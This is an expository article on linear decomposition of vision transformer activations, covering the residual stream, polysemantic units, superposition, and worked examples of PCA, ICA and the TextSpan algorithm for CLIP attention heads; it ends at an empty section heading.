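# Linear decomposition of vision transformer activations that mix several concepts

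## Vision transformers, attention heads and units with several meanings

Linear decomposition is a family of methods for working out what a neural network represents internally. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear decomposition rewrites such a list as a weighted sum of fixed directions, in the hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept, such as a colour, a letter or a kind of animal. Researchers apply these methods to vision transformers, a widely used type of image model, because the individual parts of these models are hard to interpret. The same part may respond to both doughnuts and carrots, so removing it to suppress one concept would also damage the other.

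A part that responds to several unrelated concepts is a polysemous unit (usually called "polysemantic" in the literature), while a part that responds to only one is monosemantic. The way a vision transformer processes an image determines which parts there are to examine and makes it possible to decompose their outputs into sums.

### From image to residual stream

A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of equal squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives 256 patches. A linear map turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector of *d* numbers, and the model adds a positional embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The model also uses a class token, a vector that does not correspond to any patch. The class token starts out the same for every image, and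 its final state is the model's output.

The tokens then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. Neither part overwrites the tokens: each computes an update, and the model adds that update to what was already there. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write layer *l* as two steps, where *Z* holds all the tokens:

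$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, the final state of the class token is the starting state plus everything that any layer added along the way. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their outputs also add up. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, therefore write the final state *Y* as

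$$Y = X_0 + \sum_{l,h} H_{l,h} + \sum_{l} M_l$$

where $X_0$ is the initial embedding, $H_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*, and $M_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer *l*. ViT-Large, a common size of vision transformer, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so the sum has 384 head terms and 24 MLP terms. The starting class token carries no information about the image, and the MLPs never move information from one token to another. Whatever distinguishes one image from another in *Y* must therefore have reached the class token through attention.

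### One head's contribution

For the class token, an attention head computes one weight $\alpha_i$ for every token *i*. It compares a query vector derived from the class token with a key vector derived from token *i*, then rescales the results so that the weights are positive and sum to one. A value matrix $W_V$ maps each token to a shorter vector, of length *d* divided by the number of heads, and the head takes the weighted average of these vectors. The layer concatenates the averages from all its heads and multiplies the result by an output matrix.

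That last multiplication seems to mix the heads together, but it does not. Multiplying a joined vector by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each piece by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products. Each head thus has a private block $W_O$, and the product $W_{VO} = W_O W_V$ describes everything the head does to a token once the attention weights are known:

$$H_{l,h} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i^{l,h}\, W_{VO}^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}$$

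Here $z_i^{l-1}$ is token *i* as it enters the layer. If the output matrix comes with a bias vector, Basile and colleagues divide that vector equally among the heads.

The attention weights change from image to image, but $W_{VO}$ stays fixed and passes everything through the short vector. Apart from the constant bias, the head's contribution is therefore confined to a small subspace, which in ViT-Large has at most a sixteenth of the stream's dimensions. In addition, $W_O$ and $W_V$ affect the output only through their product. Rotating the short vector by any rotation *R* and undoing the rotation in the output block would leave the model's behavior unchanged, since $(W_O R^{-1})(R W_V) = W_O W_V$. There is therefore no reason to expect each coordinate inside a head to match a concept.

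### CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2

Most of the work on attention heads in vision transformers uses CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. Training on batches of captioned images adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption and lower its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The shared space allows zero-shot classification, which is classification without training on the specific classes. One encodes a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for each class and picks the class whose sentence is closest to the image. The shared space also lets researchers name a direction inside the image encoder by comparing it with the encodings of phrases.

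OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. Gandelsman and colleagues used three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned images. The model names, ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, give the size (base, large or huge) and the width of a patch in pixels.

DINOv2 learned from images without captions. Its layers work the same way and the residual-stream sum also holds, but it has no text encoder to name directions. Basile and colleagues instead average the representations of each class's training images and use the resulting prototype in place of an encoded sentence. This method is more limited than free text because it requires existing images of each class.

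### Layer normalisation and direct effects

The sum above gives *Y*, but CLIP then applies layer normalisation and a projection matrix *P* into the shared space before it compares an image with a text. The projection is linear, so it distributes over the sum. Layer normalisation, which is not linear, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on all the components of the sum together.

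Gandelsman and colleagues get around this by running the model on an image and recording the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that occur. For that image the two are now plain numbers. Writing $s = \gamma / \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the image representation becomes

$$P\,\mathrm{LN}(Y) = \sum_{u} P(s \odot u) + P(\beta - \mu s)$$

where *u* runs over the terms of the sum and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The scale *s* goes into the projection matrix, and each term receives an equal share of the remainder. The sum is then exact for each image. It does depend on a convention, though, because the equal split of the remainder is a choice, and because $\sigma$ ties the size of each head's contribution to what all the other components did on the same image.

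The other normalisations inside the network are easier to handle. These models are "pre-norm" transformers, which normalise the input to each attention layer and each MLP but not the output, so we only have to replace $z_i$ in the head formula with its normalised version.

A term in this sum is the component's direct effect, meaning what it adds to the output itself. Any effect it has through later layers is counted under those layers. Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects by mean-ablation: they replaced a component's term with its average over the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and recorded how far zero-shot accuracy fell. The table gives their results for two replacements. The last column also averages out what the class token passes to itself through attention.

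| Model | Unchanged | MLP terms averaged | MLP and class-token terms averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Averaging out all the attention layers except the last four also changed accuracy little, while averaging out the last four reduced it drastically. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore analyzed only those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-Large. These results don't show that the model can do without the MLPs or the early layers, because both remained fully active in the test and continued to shape the tokens that the late heads use. The test also covers only one task, naming the main object in a photograph, and a component that matters little for this task could matter more for another.

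### Polysemy in a neuron, a head and a direction

A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's activations, such as one hidden unit of an MLP. It gives one number per image, so researchers usually study it by collecting the images with the highest values. If those images fall into groups with nothing in common, the neuron is polysemous. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two such neurons in models that process images and text together. One responds strongly to donuts and to carrots, and the other responds to people in some images and to brackets in others.

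Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turned this kind of inspection into a score. They take the images that activate a neuron most strongly, 30 of them in the ImageNet experiments, and encode each with a second model such as CLIP or DINOv2. They then split the encodings into two groups with a standard clustering method. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the sums of the two groups, so it is close to zero when the groups show similar things and rises as they diverge. In user studies with more than 200 participants, this score and the paper's related measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgements. The score depends on which images the second model encodes as similar, and because it uses only two groups, it can't be used to distinguish a neuron with two meanings from one with five.

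An attention head outputs a vector, so its output can vary in many directions at once. The head is polysemous if those directions represent unrelated things. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, lists the text descriptions that account for most of the variation in a head's output. For head 8 of layer 22 in ViT-L, the first five descriptions all concern letters of the alphabet. For head 4 of layer 21, they concern dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a mixed list like the second may arise because the head has no coherent property, because the pool of descriptions lacks the right phrase, or because the head makes sense only in combination with others. A head that does handle several concepts may still represent each concept along its own direction, in which case a change of axes is enough to separate them.

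A single direction can also have several meanings. Basile and colleagues computed the principal components of each head, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much variance they capture, and matched them with the same pool of descriptions. The second component of the letters head matched a combination of the letters G and J, Monument Valley, an enchanting fantasy world and a labyrinth, although the head had looked coherent in the TextSpan list. However, the matching method is greedy. It picks the best description first and then fits the remainder, so later entries may be corrections to earlier ones rather than separate meanings.

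These judgements depend on which concepts the observer has in mind. Dreyer and colleagues describe a convolutional network that used one concept to detect both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a long white corded coat. Someone who sorts images by object would call that unit polysemantic, while someone who looks at texture would call it monosemantic because it detects white cords.

### Superposition and other explanations

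Polysemy means that a unit responds to several concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Writers often use the two terms as synonyms, but a unit can be polysemous for other reasons.

Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a model encodes concepts as directions whose contributions add up. In symbols, an activation vector *x* is approximately

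$$x \approx \sum_{j} a_j f_j$$

where $f_j$ is a direction of length one for concept *j* and $a_j$ is the strength of that concept in the image. The residual-stream sum does not establish this. That sum runs over heads and MLPs and holds for any network with this architecture, even one with random weights. Whether the contributions also divide into concepts is an empirical matter.

If the hypothesis holds and the directions are orthogonal, one recovers the strength of a concept by taking the dot product of *x* with its direction. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal ones grows exponentially with *d*. The cost of using them is interference:

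$$\langle x, f_k \rangle = a_k + \sum_{j \neq k} a_j \langle f_j, f_k \rangle$$

The second term stays small as long as the directions are nearly orthogonal and each image contains few concepts. Most images contain no bridge, no letter R and no castle, so packing such concepts together can benefit a model considerably while causing only occasional errors. When there are more concepts than neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one concept.

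Polysemy can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own. Suppose a model has two neurons and two concepts with strengths *a* and *b*. If the first neuron carries *a + b* and the second carries *a − b*, both neurons respond to both concepts, yet the concepts lie on orthogonal directions, rotated away from the neurons' axes. This arrangement can be useful. For example, a network can multiply two quantities using the identity $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$, and a neuron that computes *x + y* will then respond to either quantity. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) names both rotated axes and an excess of concepts as causes of polysemy in the units of convolutional networks.

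The remaining explanations do not assume the linear representation hypothesis. A model may encode a concept non-linearly, for instance along a curve, so that no single direction captures it. Or it may use a compositional code that has no features at all. For example, ten neurons that are each on or off can give each of 1,024 memorised images its own binary number. Each neuron would then respond to half of the images, but no neuron or direction would correspond to a concept. Theoretical constructions of this kind tend to need extremely large or small weights, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce them, though a network that has to memorise a lot of unrelated data could conceivably learn something similar.

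Which method can work depends on which of these explanations is correct. If the concepts are orthogonal, a rotation is enough to separate them, and principal component analysis may find it. Under superposition, there are more concepts than axes, so no rotation can separate them all, and the dictionary needs more entries than the space has dimensions. A list of directions is the wrong kind of description for non-linear and compositional codes. Superposition probably explains much of the polysemy that researchers observe, but a unit's polysemous responses alone cannot show which explanation applies to it.

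### The comparison with convolutional networks

Researchers often describe vision transformers as more polysemous than convolutional networks, the older type of image model, which slides small filters across the picture. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, state this as background and cite three works for it. Two concern the theory of transformers and small toy networks, while the third, by Dreyer and colleagues, reports a measurement on image models.

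Kim and colleagues collected their own human ratings to compare raw neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. They sampled 640 visualisations of neurons and features per layer and rated them without knowing which was which. They also ran a user study with 16 participants from outside the field. Both groups found the neurons less interpretable than the features at every layer. This is good evidence that neurons in vision transformers are hard to interpret, but the study did not test convolutional neurons in the same way.

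Dreyer and colleagues measured the clarity of each neuron, which is the average similarity between the images that activate it most, in the second-to-last layer of popular networks trained on ImageNet. Neurons in ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, had higher clarity than those in vision transformers. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNets use the activation function ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and so ties a high activation to a specific pattern in the input. Vision transformers often don't use ReLU, and they think this lets several concepts overlap in one neuron. They did not test this by training the same network with and without ReLU.

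Network width and training also affected these measures. The narrow ResNet18 was more polysemous than wider ResNets, and a ResNet50 trained for longer had clearer neurons than the standard version. Penalizing activation size during training made neurons more specific and less polysemous. A gap between two families of pre-trained models could therefore come partly from width or training. It could also come from the choice of axes. In a standard vision transformer, the vector just before the classifier is the class token's final state in the residual stream, and the way the stream sums layer outputs doesn't tie a concept to a particular coordinate. Clarity could therefore be low along those coordinates even if other directions in the space are clean.

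*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports large experiments in which people judged individual units from a range of models. Neither architecture, model size, dataset size nor training scheme improved interpretability. This seems to conflict with the findings of Dreyer and colleagues on architecture and longer training. The two studies measured interpretability differently, one by human performance and the other by similarity scores from a second model, and both examined units along the network's own axes.

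*VisionLogic* (2025) uses predicates, which are tests on single features of the network, and finds a many-to-many relationship between predicates and visual concepts in both a ResNet and a vision transformer. In the examples shown, the transformer involved more predicates per concept, while the ResNet's encodings were sparser and more distinct. This qualitative observation concerns one concept spread over many units, which often accompanies polysemy but is a separate property. The claim about vision transformers is therefore supported by one direct measurement, made on neurons in a single late layer. The comparison cannot be made in this form for attention heads, because standard ResNets have none.

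## A worked example: when principal components recover mixed concepts

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the axes of a set of activations with new orthogonal axes, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Whether the new axes line up with concepts depends on how the model arranges its concepts. Two-dimensional examples with known concepts are enough to show when PCA works and how it fails.

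### The covariance matrix and its eigenvectors

Take *n* images and record a vector $x_i$ of *d* activations for each, such as the contribution of one attention head. Subtract the average vector, so that every coordinate has mean zero, and compute the covariance matrix:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} x_i x_i^\top$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix $C$ are the variances of the coordinates. The other entries are covariances, which measure how much two coordinates vary together. Along any unit vector *u*, the data have variance $u^\top C u$. The first principal component is the direction that maximizes this variance. Each later component, up to the *d*th, is the direction of largest variance orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

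In practice no search is necessary. As Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, derives, the components are the eigenvectors of *C*, meaning the directions that *C* stretches without turning:

$$C p_k = \lambda_k p_k$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along $p_k$, and dividing it by the sum of the eigenvalues gives the share of variance that the component explains. The coordinates of the data along the new axes are uncorrelated.

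Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same result by another route. Stack the centred vectors as the rows of a matrix *X*. SVD factors it as $X = U S V^\top$, where the columns of *U* and of *V* are orthonormal and *S* is diagonal, with non-negative entries $\sigma_k$ called singular values. Substituting this into the covariance gives

$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X = V \,\frac{S^2}{n}\, V^\top$$

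The columns of *V* are therefore the principal components, and $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2 / n$. Applying SVD to a head's weights instead gives different directions, because that calculation uses no images.

PCA comes with a guarantee: no other set of *k* directions reconstructs the data with a smaller mean squared error than the first *k* components. This guarantee concerns reconstruction only. To find out whether the components match concepts, we need a model of how the concepts produce the data. The examples below use the linear representation hypothesis, $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, with independent strengths $a_j$ that have mean zero and variance $v_j$. Independence removes all the cross terms from the covariance, which leaves

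$$C = \sum_j v_j f_j f_j^\top$$

### Two concepts at right angles

Suppose two polysemous neurons represent two concepts, snow and wheels, along the directions $f_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. If snow has variance 4 and wheels variance 1, the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{4}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

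Multiplying *C* by (1, 1) gives (4, 4), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvectors are therefore the two concept directions, with eigenvalues 4 and 1. PCA has undone the 45-degree rotation, and the first component, snow, explains 80% of the variance.

If both concepts instead have variance 1 and their directions stay the same, the covariance matrix becomes the identity matrix, so the variance is 1 along every direction. The concept axes are then valid principal components, but so are the neuron axes and every other pair of perpendicular axes.

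PCA software still returns one pair of axes here, because the covariance of a finite sample is never exactly the identity, but which pair it returns depends on chance. For a two-by-two covariance matrix with diagonal entries *p* and *q* and off-diagonal entry *r*, the first component makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, where $\tan 2\theta = 2r/(p-q)$. Suppose a sample has variances of 1.01 and 0.99 along the concept directions and a covariance of 0.01 between them. Then $\tan 2\theta = 1$, and the first component is 22.5 degrees away from the snow direction. With variances of 4 and 1, the same covariance would turn the component by only 0.2 degrees.

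Close eigenvalues could therefore make components change from one sample to the next. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that PCA concepts were highly unstable when extracted from different subsets of the data, using the second-to-last layer of three convolutional networks. The most stable concepts came from k-means clustering and from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates positive activations as sums of positive parts. The comparison does not show whether close eigenvalues caused the instability.

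### Two concepts 60 degrees apart

Next, let both concepts have variance 1, but place their directions 60 degrees apart, at $f_1 = (1, 0)$ and $f_2 = (1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$. The covariance matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.433\\0.433&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first component points along $f_1 + f_2$, exactly halfway between the concepts and 30 degrees from each. It explains 1.5/2, or 75%, of the variance. The second component points along $f_1 - f_2$. The coordinates of an image on the two components are

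$$x \cdot p_1 = 0.866\,(a_1 + a_2), \qquad x \cdot p_2 = 0.5\,(a_1 - a_2)$$

Both components are polysemous, since the first rises with either concept and the second rises with one and falls with the other. They are uncorrelated, as PCA requires, because the covariance of $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$ is the difference between the variances of $a_1$ and $a_2$, which is zero.

For two concepts of equal variance at any acute angle $\phi$, the first component explains $(1 + \cos\phi)/2$ of the variance. At 20 degrees this is 97%, so a component can explain almost all the variance and still blend two concepts.

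Unequal variances help only partly. If the concept along $f_1$ has variance 4 and the other has variance 1, the first component is 7 degrees from the stronger concept, which is close enough for most purposes. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 37 degrees from the weaker concept.

The data still contain the information needed to separate the concepts. The vector $w = (1, -1/\sqrt{3})$ is perpendicular to $f_2$, and its dot product with *x* is exactly $a_1$. But *w* is not parallel to $f_1$. When concepts overlap, the direction used to read a concept's strength differs from the direction along which the model writes it, and a set of perpendicular axes cannot supply both.

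### Three concepts in two dimensions

Finally, place three concepts of variance 1 at 120 degrees to one another, at $(1, 0)$, $(-1/2, \sqrt{3}/2)$ and $(-1/2, -\sqrt{3}/2)$. This is a small case of superposition. The off-diagonal terms cancel, and each diagonal entry adds up to 1.5:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The covariance is isotropic, meaning the variance is equal in all directions, so PCA has no preferred component. The same is true of two perpendicular concepts with equal variance, but there a correct pair of axes exists, even though PCA cannot identify it. With three concepts, no pair of axes can represent them all.

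The strengths are also ambiguous. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves *x* unchanged, and no linear read-out can recover them. Further assumptions can help. If each image contained at most one of the concepts, the data would lie along three distinct lines, and one could tell the concepts apart by eye. The covariance matrix would still be isotropic, so it would not reveal these lines. Methods that learn dictionaries with more entries than dimensions rely on such sparsity assumptions.

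### General conditions and the 64-dimensional head

If the concept directions are orthogonal, multiplying the covariance formula by $f_k$ gives $C f_k = v_k f_k$, so every concept direction is an eigenvector. If the variances also differ, these are the only eigenvectors with non-zero variance, up to length and sign. If several concepts share the same variance, PCA still separates the subspace they span from the rest of the space, but the axes it returns within that subspace are arbitrary. Orthogonality also limits the number of concepts to *d*.

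The covariance matrix can't show whether these conditions hold, because different arrangements of concepts can produce the same matrix. Eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5 can come from two independent, equally strong concepts 60 degrees apart. They can also come from two perpendicular, independent concepts with variances 1.5 and 0.5, which PCA recovers perfectly. Two perpendicular concepts of variance 1 give the same eigenvalues if their strengths have a correlation of 0.5, as snow and skis might in photographs. PCA then returns two blends, because it converts co-occurrence in the images into a shared direction. Choosing between these three arrangements requires other evidence, such as what the images along each component show.

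In ViT-Large, each attention head's output passes through a vector with 1,024/16 = 64 entries. Its covariance matrix therefore has at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, so PCA can return at most 64 meaningful directions. If the head represents 65 or more concepts linearly, their directions cannot all be orthogonal, and PCA cannot recover them all. Suppose a head represented 128 equally strong concepts as two sets of 64 orthogonal directions, with one set rotated relative to the other. Each set would contribute an identity matrix to the covariance within the head's subspace. The total would be twice the identity, so the variance would be equal in every direction and PCA could not single out the concepts, as with the three concepts in two dimensions. PCA can also fail with 64 or fewer concepts, because training need not make their directions orthogonal.

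Distinct variances are also hard to get in a space of this size. Basile and colleagues found that the first component explains on average about 10% of the variance in the late heads of ViT-Large models. The other 63 components' shares lie between that figure and zero, so the average gap between neighbouring shares is at most about 0.16 percentage points. A large sample can resolve small gaps, but the variances also depend on which images are in the sample. Adding photographs of dogs can change the variance of a dog concept, and so mix it with components of similar variance or change their order.

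### High variance and relevance

PCA ranks components by variance, which may not match their importance. Shlens lists among PCA's assumptions that large variances have important structure, and calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. In his example, three cameras film a ball on a spring. The cameras record six coordinates, but the ball moves along a single line, and the small spread away from that line is measurement noise, so it makes sense to discard the low-variance components. A network computes its activations from the image, so they contain no measurement noise of this kind, and a low-variance component may be an exact record of something rare or subtle.

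A rare concept can have low variance even if it is strong when it appears. A concept that is present with strength *s* in a fraction *q* of images, and otherwise absent, has variance $q(1-q)s^2$. A concept with strength 1 in half of all images therefore has variance 0.25, while one with strength 3 in 1% of images has a variance of only about 0.09.

Relevance also depends on how the rest of the system uses a component. In zero-shot classification, CLIP's choice between two classes with text vectors $t_A$ and $t_B$ depends on the dot product of the image representation with the difference $t_A - t_B$, and component *k* contributes a variance of $\lambda_k (p_k \cdot (t_A - t_B))^2$ to that product. A component with variance 4 and an overlap of 0.1 with the difference contributes 0.04, while one with variance 1 and an overlap of 0.5 contributes 0.25, more than six times as much. Basile and colleagues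 therefore learn task-specific weights for the components instead of ranking them by variance.

Ranking components by variance can be misleading. When the concepts are 60 degrees apart, keeping only the first component preserves 75% of the variance, but it preserves only the sum $a_1 + a_2$, so an image of one concept looks the same as an image of the other. The information that distinguishes them is in the discarded second component, which holds only 3% of the variance when the concepts are 20 degrees apart.

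### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear model but drops the requirement that concept directions be orthogonal. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) models the data as $x = As$, where *s* holds the independent strengths and the columns of the square matrix *A* are the unknown concept directions. ICA estimates an unmixing matrix to recover *s* from *x*.

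ICA starts by centring the data and running PCA, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This step, called whitening, makes the covariance matrix the identity. For the two concepts 60 degrees apart, the whitened coordinates are

$$z_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as "only half ICA." Here, whitening has made the two concept directions perpendicular, leaving only a rotation of 45 degrees to find. The covariance can't identify this rotation because the whitened data have equal variance in all directions.

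ICA finds the rotation using features of the data beyond variance. A sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so ICA rotates the axes until the coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a coordinate with mean zero and variance 1, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012) explains that the absolute excess kurtosis of whitened data peaks along the independent components.

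Suppose each of the two concepts has strength 0 in 90% of images and $\sqrt{10}$ or $-\sqrt{10}$ in 5% each. The variance is 1, the average fourth power is 10, and the excess kurtosis is 7. Along a whitened direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first concept, the excess kurtosis is

$$7\,(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$$

The excess kurtosis of the whitened activations is 7 along either concept and 3.5 halfway between them, where the principal components lie. Maximising it rotates the axes by 45 degrees onto the concepts, and reversing the whitening recovers the original directions, 60 degrees apart. The same procedure also separates perpendicular concepts with equal variances.

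The solution does not determine the order, sign or scale of the components, and it depends on the concepts' strengths not being Gaussian. If both strengths were Gaussian, the whitened data would look the same after any rotation. *Tensor Methods in High Dimensional Data Analysis* (2024) states that the data determine the rotation if and only if at most one source is Gaussian, which Comon proved in 1992. Even when this condition holds, finding the rotation requires a numerical search, which can stop at a local optimum.

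Standard ICA does not solve the case of three concepts in two dimensions. The matrix *A* then has two rows and three columns, so it has no inverse, and ICA can return only two components. Kurtosis can't be used to place them, because with the same distribution of strengths the excess kurtosis is 3.5 in every direction. This is because the fourth powers of the three cosines always add up to 9/8. The sum of their sixth powers does vary with direction, so the data still contain evidence of three concepts, but two perpendicular axes cannot represent all three. Shlens notes that extended versions of ICA handle some problems of this kind by adding outside information, such as an assumed distribution of strengths.

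Real concepts may also be statistically dependent. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) applies ICA to word vectors and studies the dependence that remains between the estimated components. Whitening forces the estimated strengths to be uncorrelated, so ICA cannot correctly recover two concepts that regularly occur together, even if the model stores them along separate directions.

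### ICA on vision transformer activations

The most direct comparison of ICA and PCA on image models is in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* by Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023). They took 100 images from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and recorded the activations just before the final layer in five networks, including a CLIP-trained ViT-Base with 768 dimensions and Swin, a different kind of vision transformer. They ran both methods on each network's activations separately, then paired axes across networks by how strongly their values correlated on the same images.

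The ICA axes matched well between networks, while the PCA axes matched less clearly. One ICA axis of the ViT-Base had high values for bottles and beers, and its counterparts in three of the other networks also responded to alcoholic drinks. When Yamagiwa and colleagues used the ImageNet class names to link the images to separately trained word vectors, the matching word axis had high values for "beer", "bottle" and "wine".

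We would expect this if the networks represent similar concepts but mix them differently. Any invertible change of *A* alters the principal components, whereas ICA can still recover the same strengths. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this on word vectors by applying random rotations and rescalings before matching English words to their translations. On vectors trained separately for each language, ICA's accuracy fell only slightly, from 19.5% to 18.6%, while PCA's was below 1% with and without the transformations.

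For images, however, the evidence consists of correlation plots and heatmaps. The plots cover the 100 axes that best matched the word vectors. ICA also did better than PCA in numerical tests of interpretability, but those tests used only words. Axes that several networks share are less likely to be artifacts of one model, but they could still combine concepts that often appear together in ImageNet.

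*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (2025) uses ICA for classification from a few labelled examples. It treats CLIP's image features as a linear mixture of hidden variables and separates them with FastICA, the same algorithm that Yamagiwa and colleagues used. Because CLIP's features have length one, the method extracts at most *n* − 1 components from *n*-dimensional features. The fixed length also makes the assumption of independence harder to satisfy, since a large value on one perpendicular axis limits how large the values on the others can be.

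Both studies decompose the representation of the whole image, to which all the heads contribute. Standard ICA applied to a single head could separate overlapping concepts that PCA blends, but it would return at most 64 components.

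## TextSpan: naming the directions in CLIP's attention heads

PCA and ICA return directions without names, so someone has to look at the images along each direction and judge what they have in common. Because CLIP maps images and text into a shared space, one can instead start with thousands of named directions and search for those along which a head's contribution varies. Gandelsman and colleagues designed TextSpan to do this search for one attention head at a time.

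### The algorithm step by step

TextSpan takes as input the contributions $c_1, \dots, c_K$ that a head makes for *K* images, and the encodings $r_1, \dots, r_M$ of a pool of candidate descriptions. The contributions are taken after the final normalisation and projection map them into the shared space. Before the search starts, TextSpan projects every encoding onto the subspace that the head's contributions span, because part of each encoding, which has 768 entries in ViT-L, lies in directions that the head cannot write to.

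The algorithm then repeats three steps until it has *m* descriptions:

1. Take the dot product of every description with every contribution, and pick the description whose dot products vary most across the images: $j^* = \arg\max_j \mathrm{Var}_k \langle r_j, c_k \rangle$.
2. Remove the chosen direction from every contribution. With $u = r_{j^*} / \|r_{j^*}\|$ as that direction scaled to length one, each $c_k$ becomes $c_k - \langle c_k, u \rangle\, u$.
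3. Remove it from every description in the same way.

The last step stops the algorithm from picking a near-synonym for variation it has already explained, but it also changes what later entries in a list mean. Suppose the encodings of "A photo with the letter V" and "A photo with the letter F" have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Once TextSpan has picked the first, the remainder of the second has 0.6 of its original length and points 53 degrees away from its original direction. The second entry therefore represents only what distinguishes F from V, rather than the full meaning of the phrase.

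Variance has no sign, so a phrase can also top the list because the head's contributions often move away from it. And the score depends on the length of the description as well as its direction:

$$\mathrm{Var}_k \langle r, c_k \rangle = \|r\|^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}_k \left\langle \tfrac{r}{\|r\|}, c_k \right\rangle$$

The last factor is the variance that the description explains. The published pseudocode does not divide by $\|r\|^2$, so descriptions with a large component inside the head's subspace score higher. The algorithm therefore does not always pick the description that explains the most variance. This is probably helpful, since a phrase with only a small component in the subspace makes a poor label for it.

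### PCA restricted to text directions

TextSpan has the same aim as PCA. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of descriptions, Gandelsman and colleagues define the explained variance as

$$V(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k} \left\| \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}} (c_k - \bar{c}) \right\|^2$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the head's average contribution and $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ projects onto the span of the descriptions. If one could use any *m* directions, the first *m* principal components would maximise this quantity. TextSpan may use only directions that belong to a phrase in the pool. No formula gives the best set under that restriction, so the algorithm picks one description at a time and never revisits a choice.

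The two overlapping concepts from the previous section show the effect of the restriction. They had variance 1 and directions 60 degrees apart, and PCA returned two blends. Suppose the concepts are snow and wheels, and the pool contains only these two words, with encodings that match the two directions exactly. The contributions have a variance of 1.25 along either word, so the words tie, and TextSpan picks whichever comes first, say "snow". Removing that direction leaves only variation proportional to the strength of wheels, so the second pick is "wheels". Both names are correct, but the coordinate along "snow" equals $a_1 + a_2/2$, so it also rises with the strength of wheels.

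Adding one phrase to the pool changes this result. If the encoding of "a car in the snow" has the same length as the other two and lies halfway between them, the variance along it is 1.5, and TextSpan picks it first. Restricting the search to text can separate concepts that PCA blends, depending on what the pool contains.

### The match with simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit

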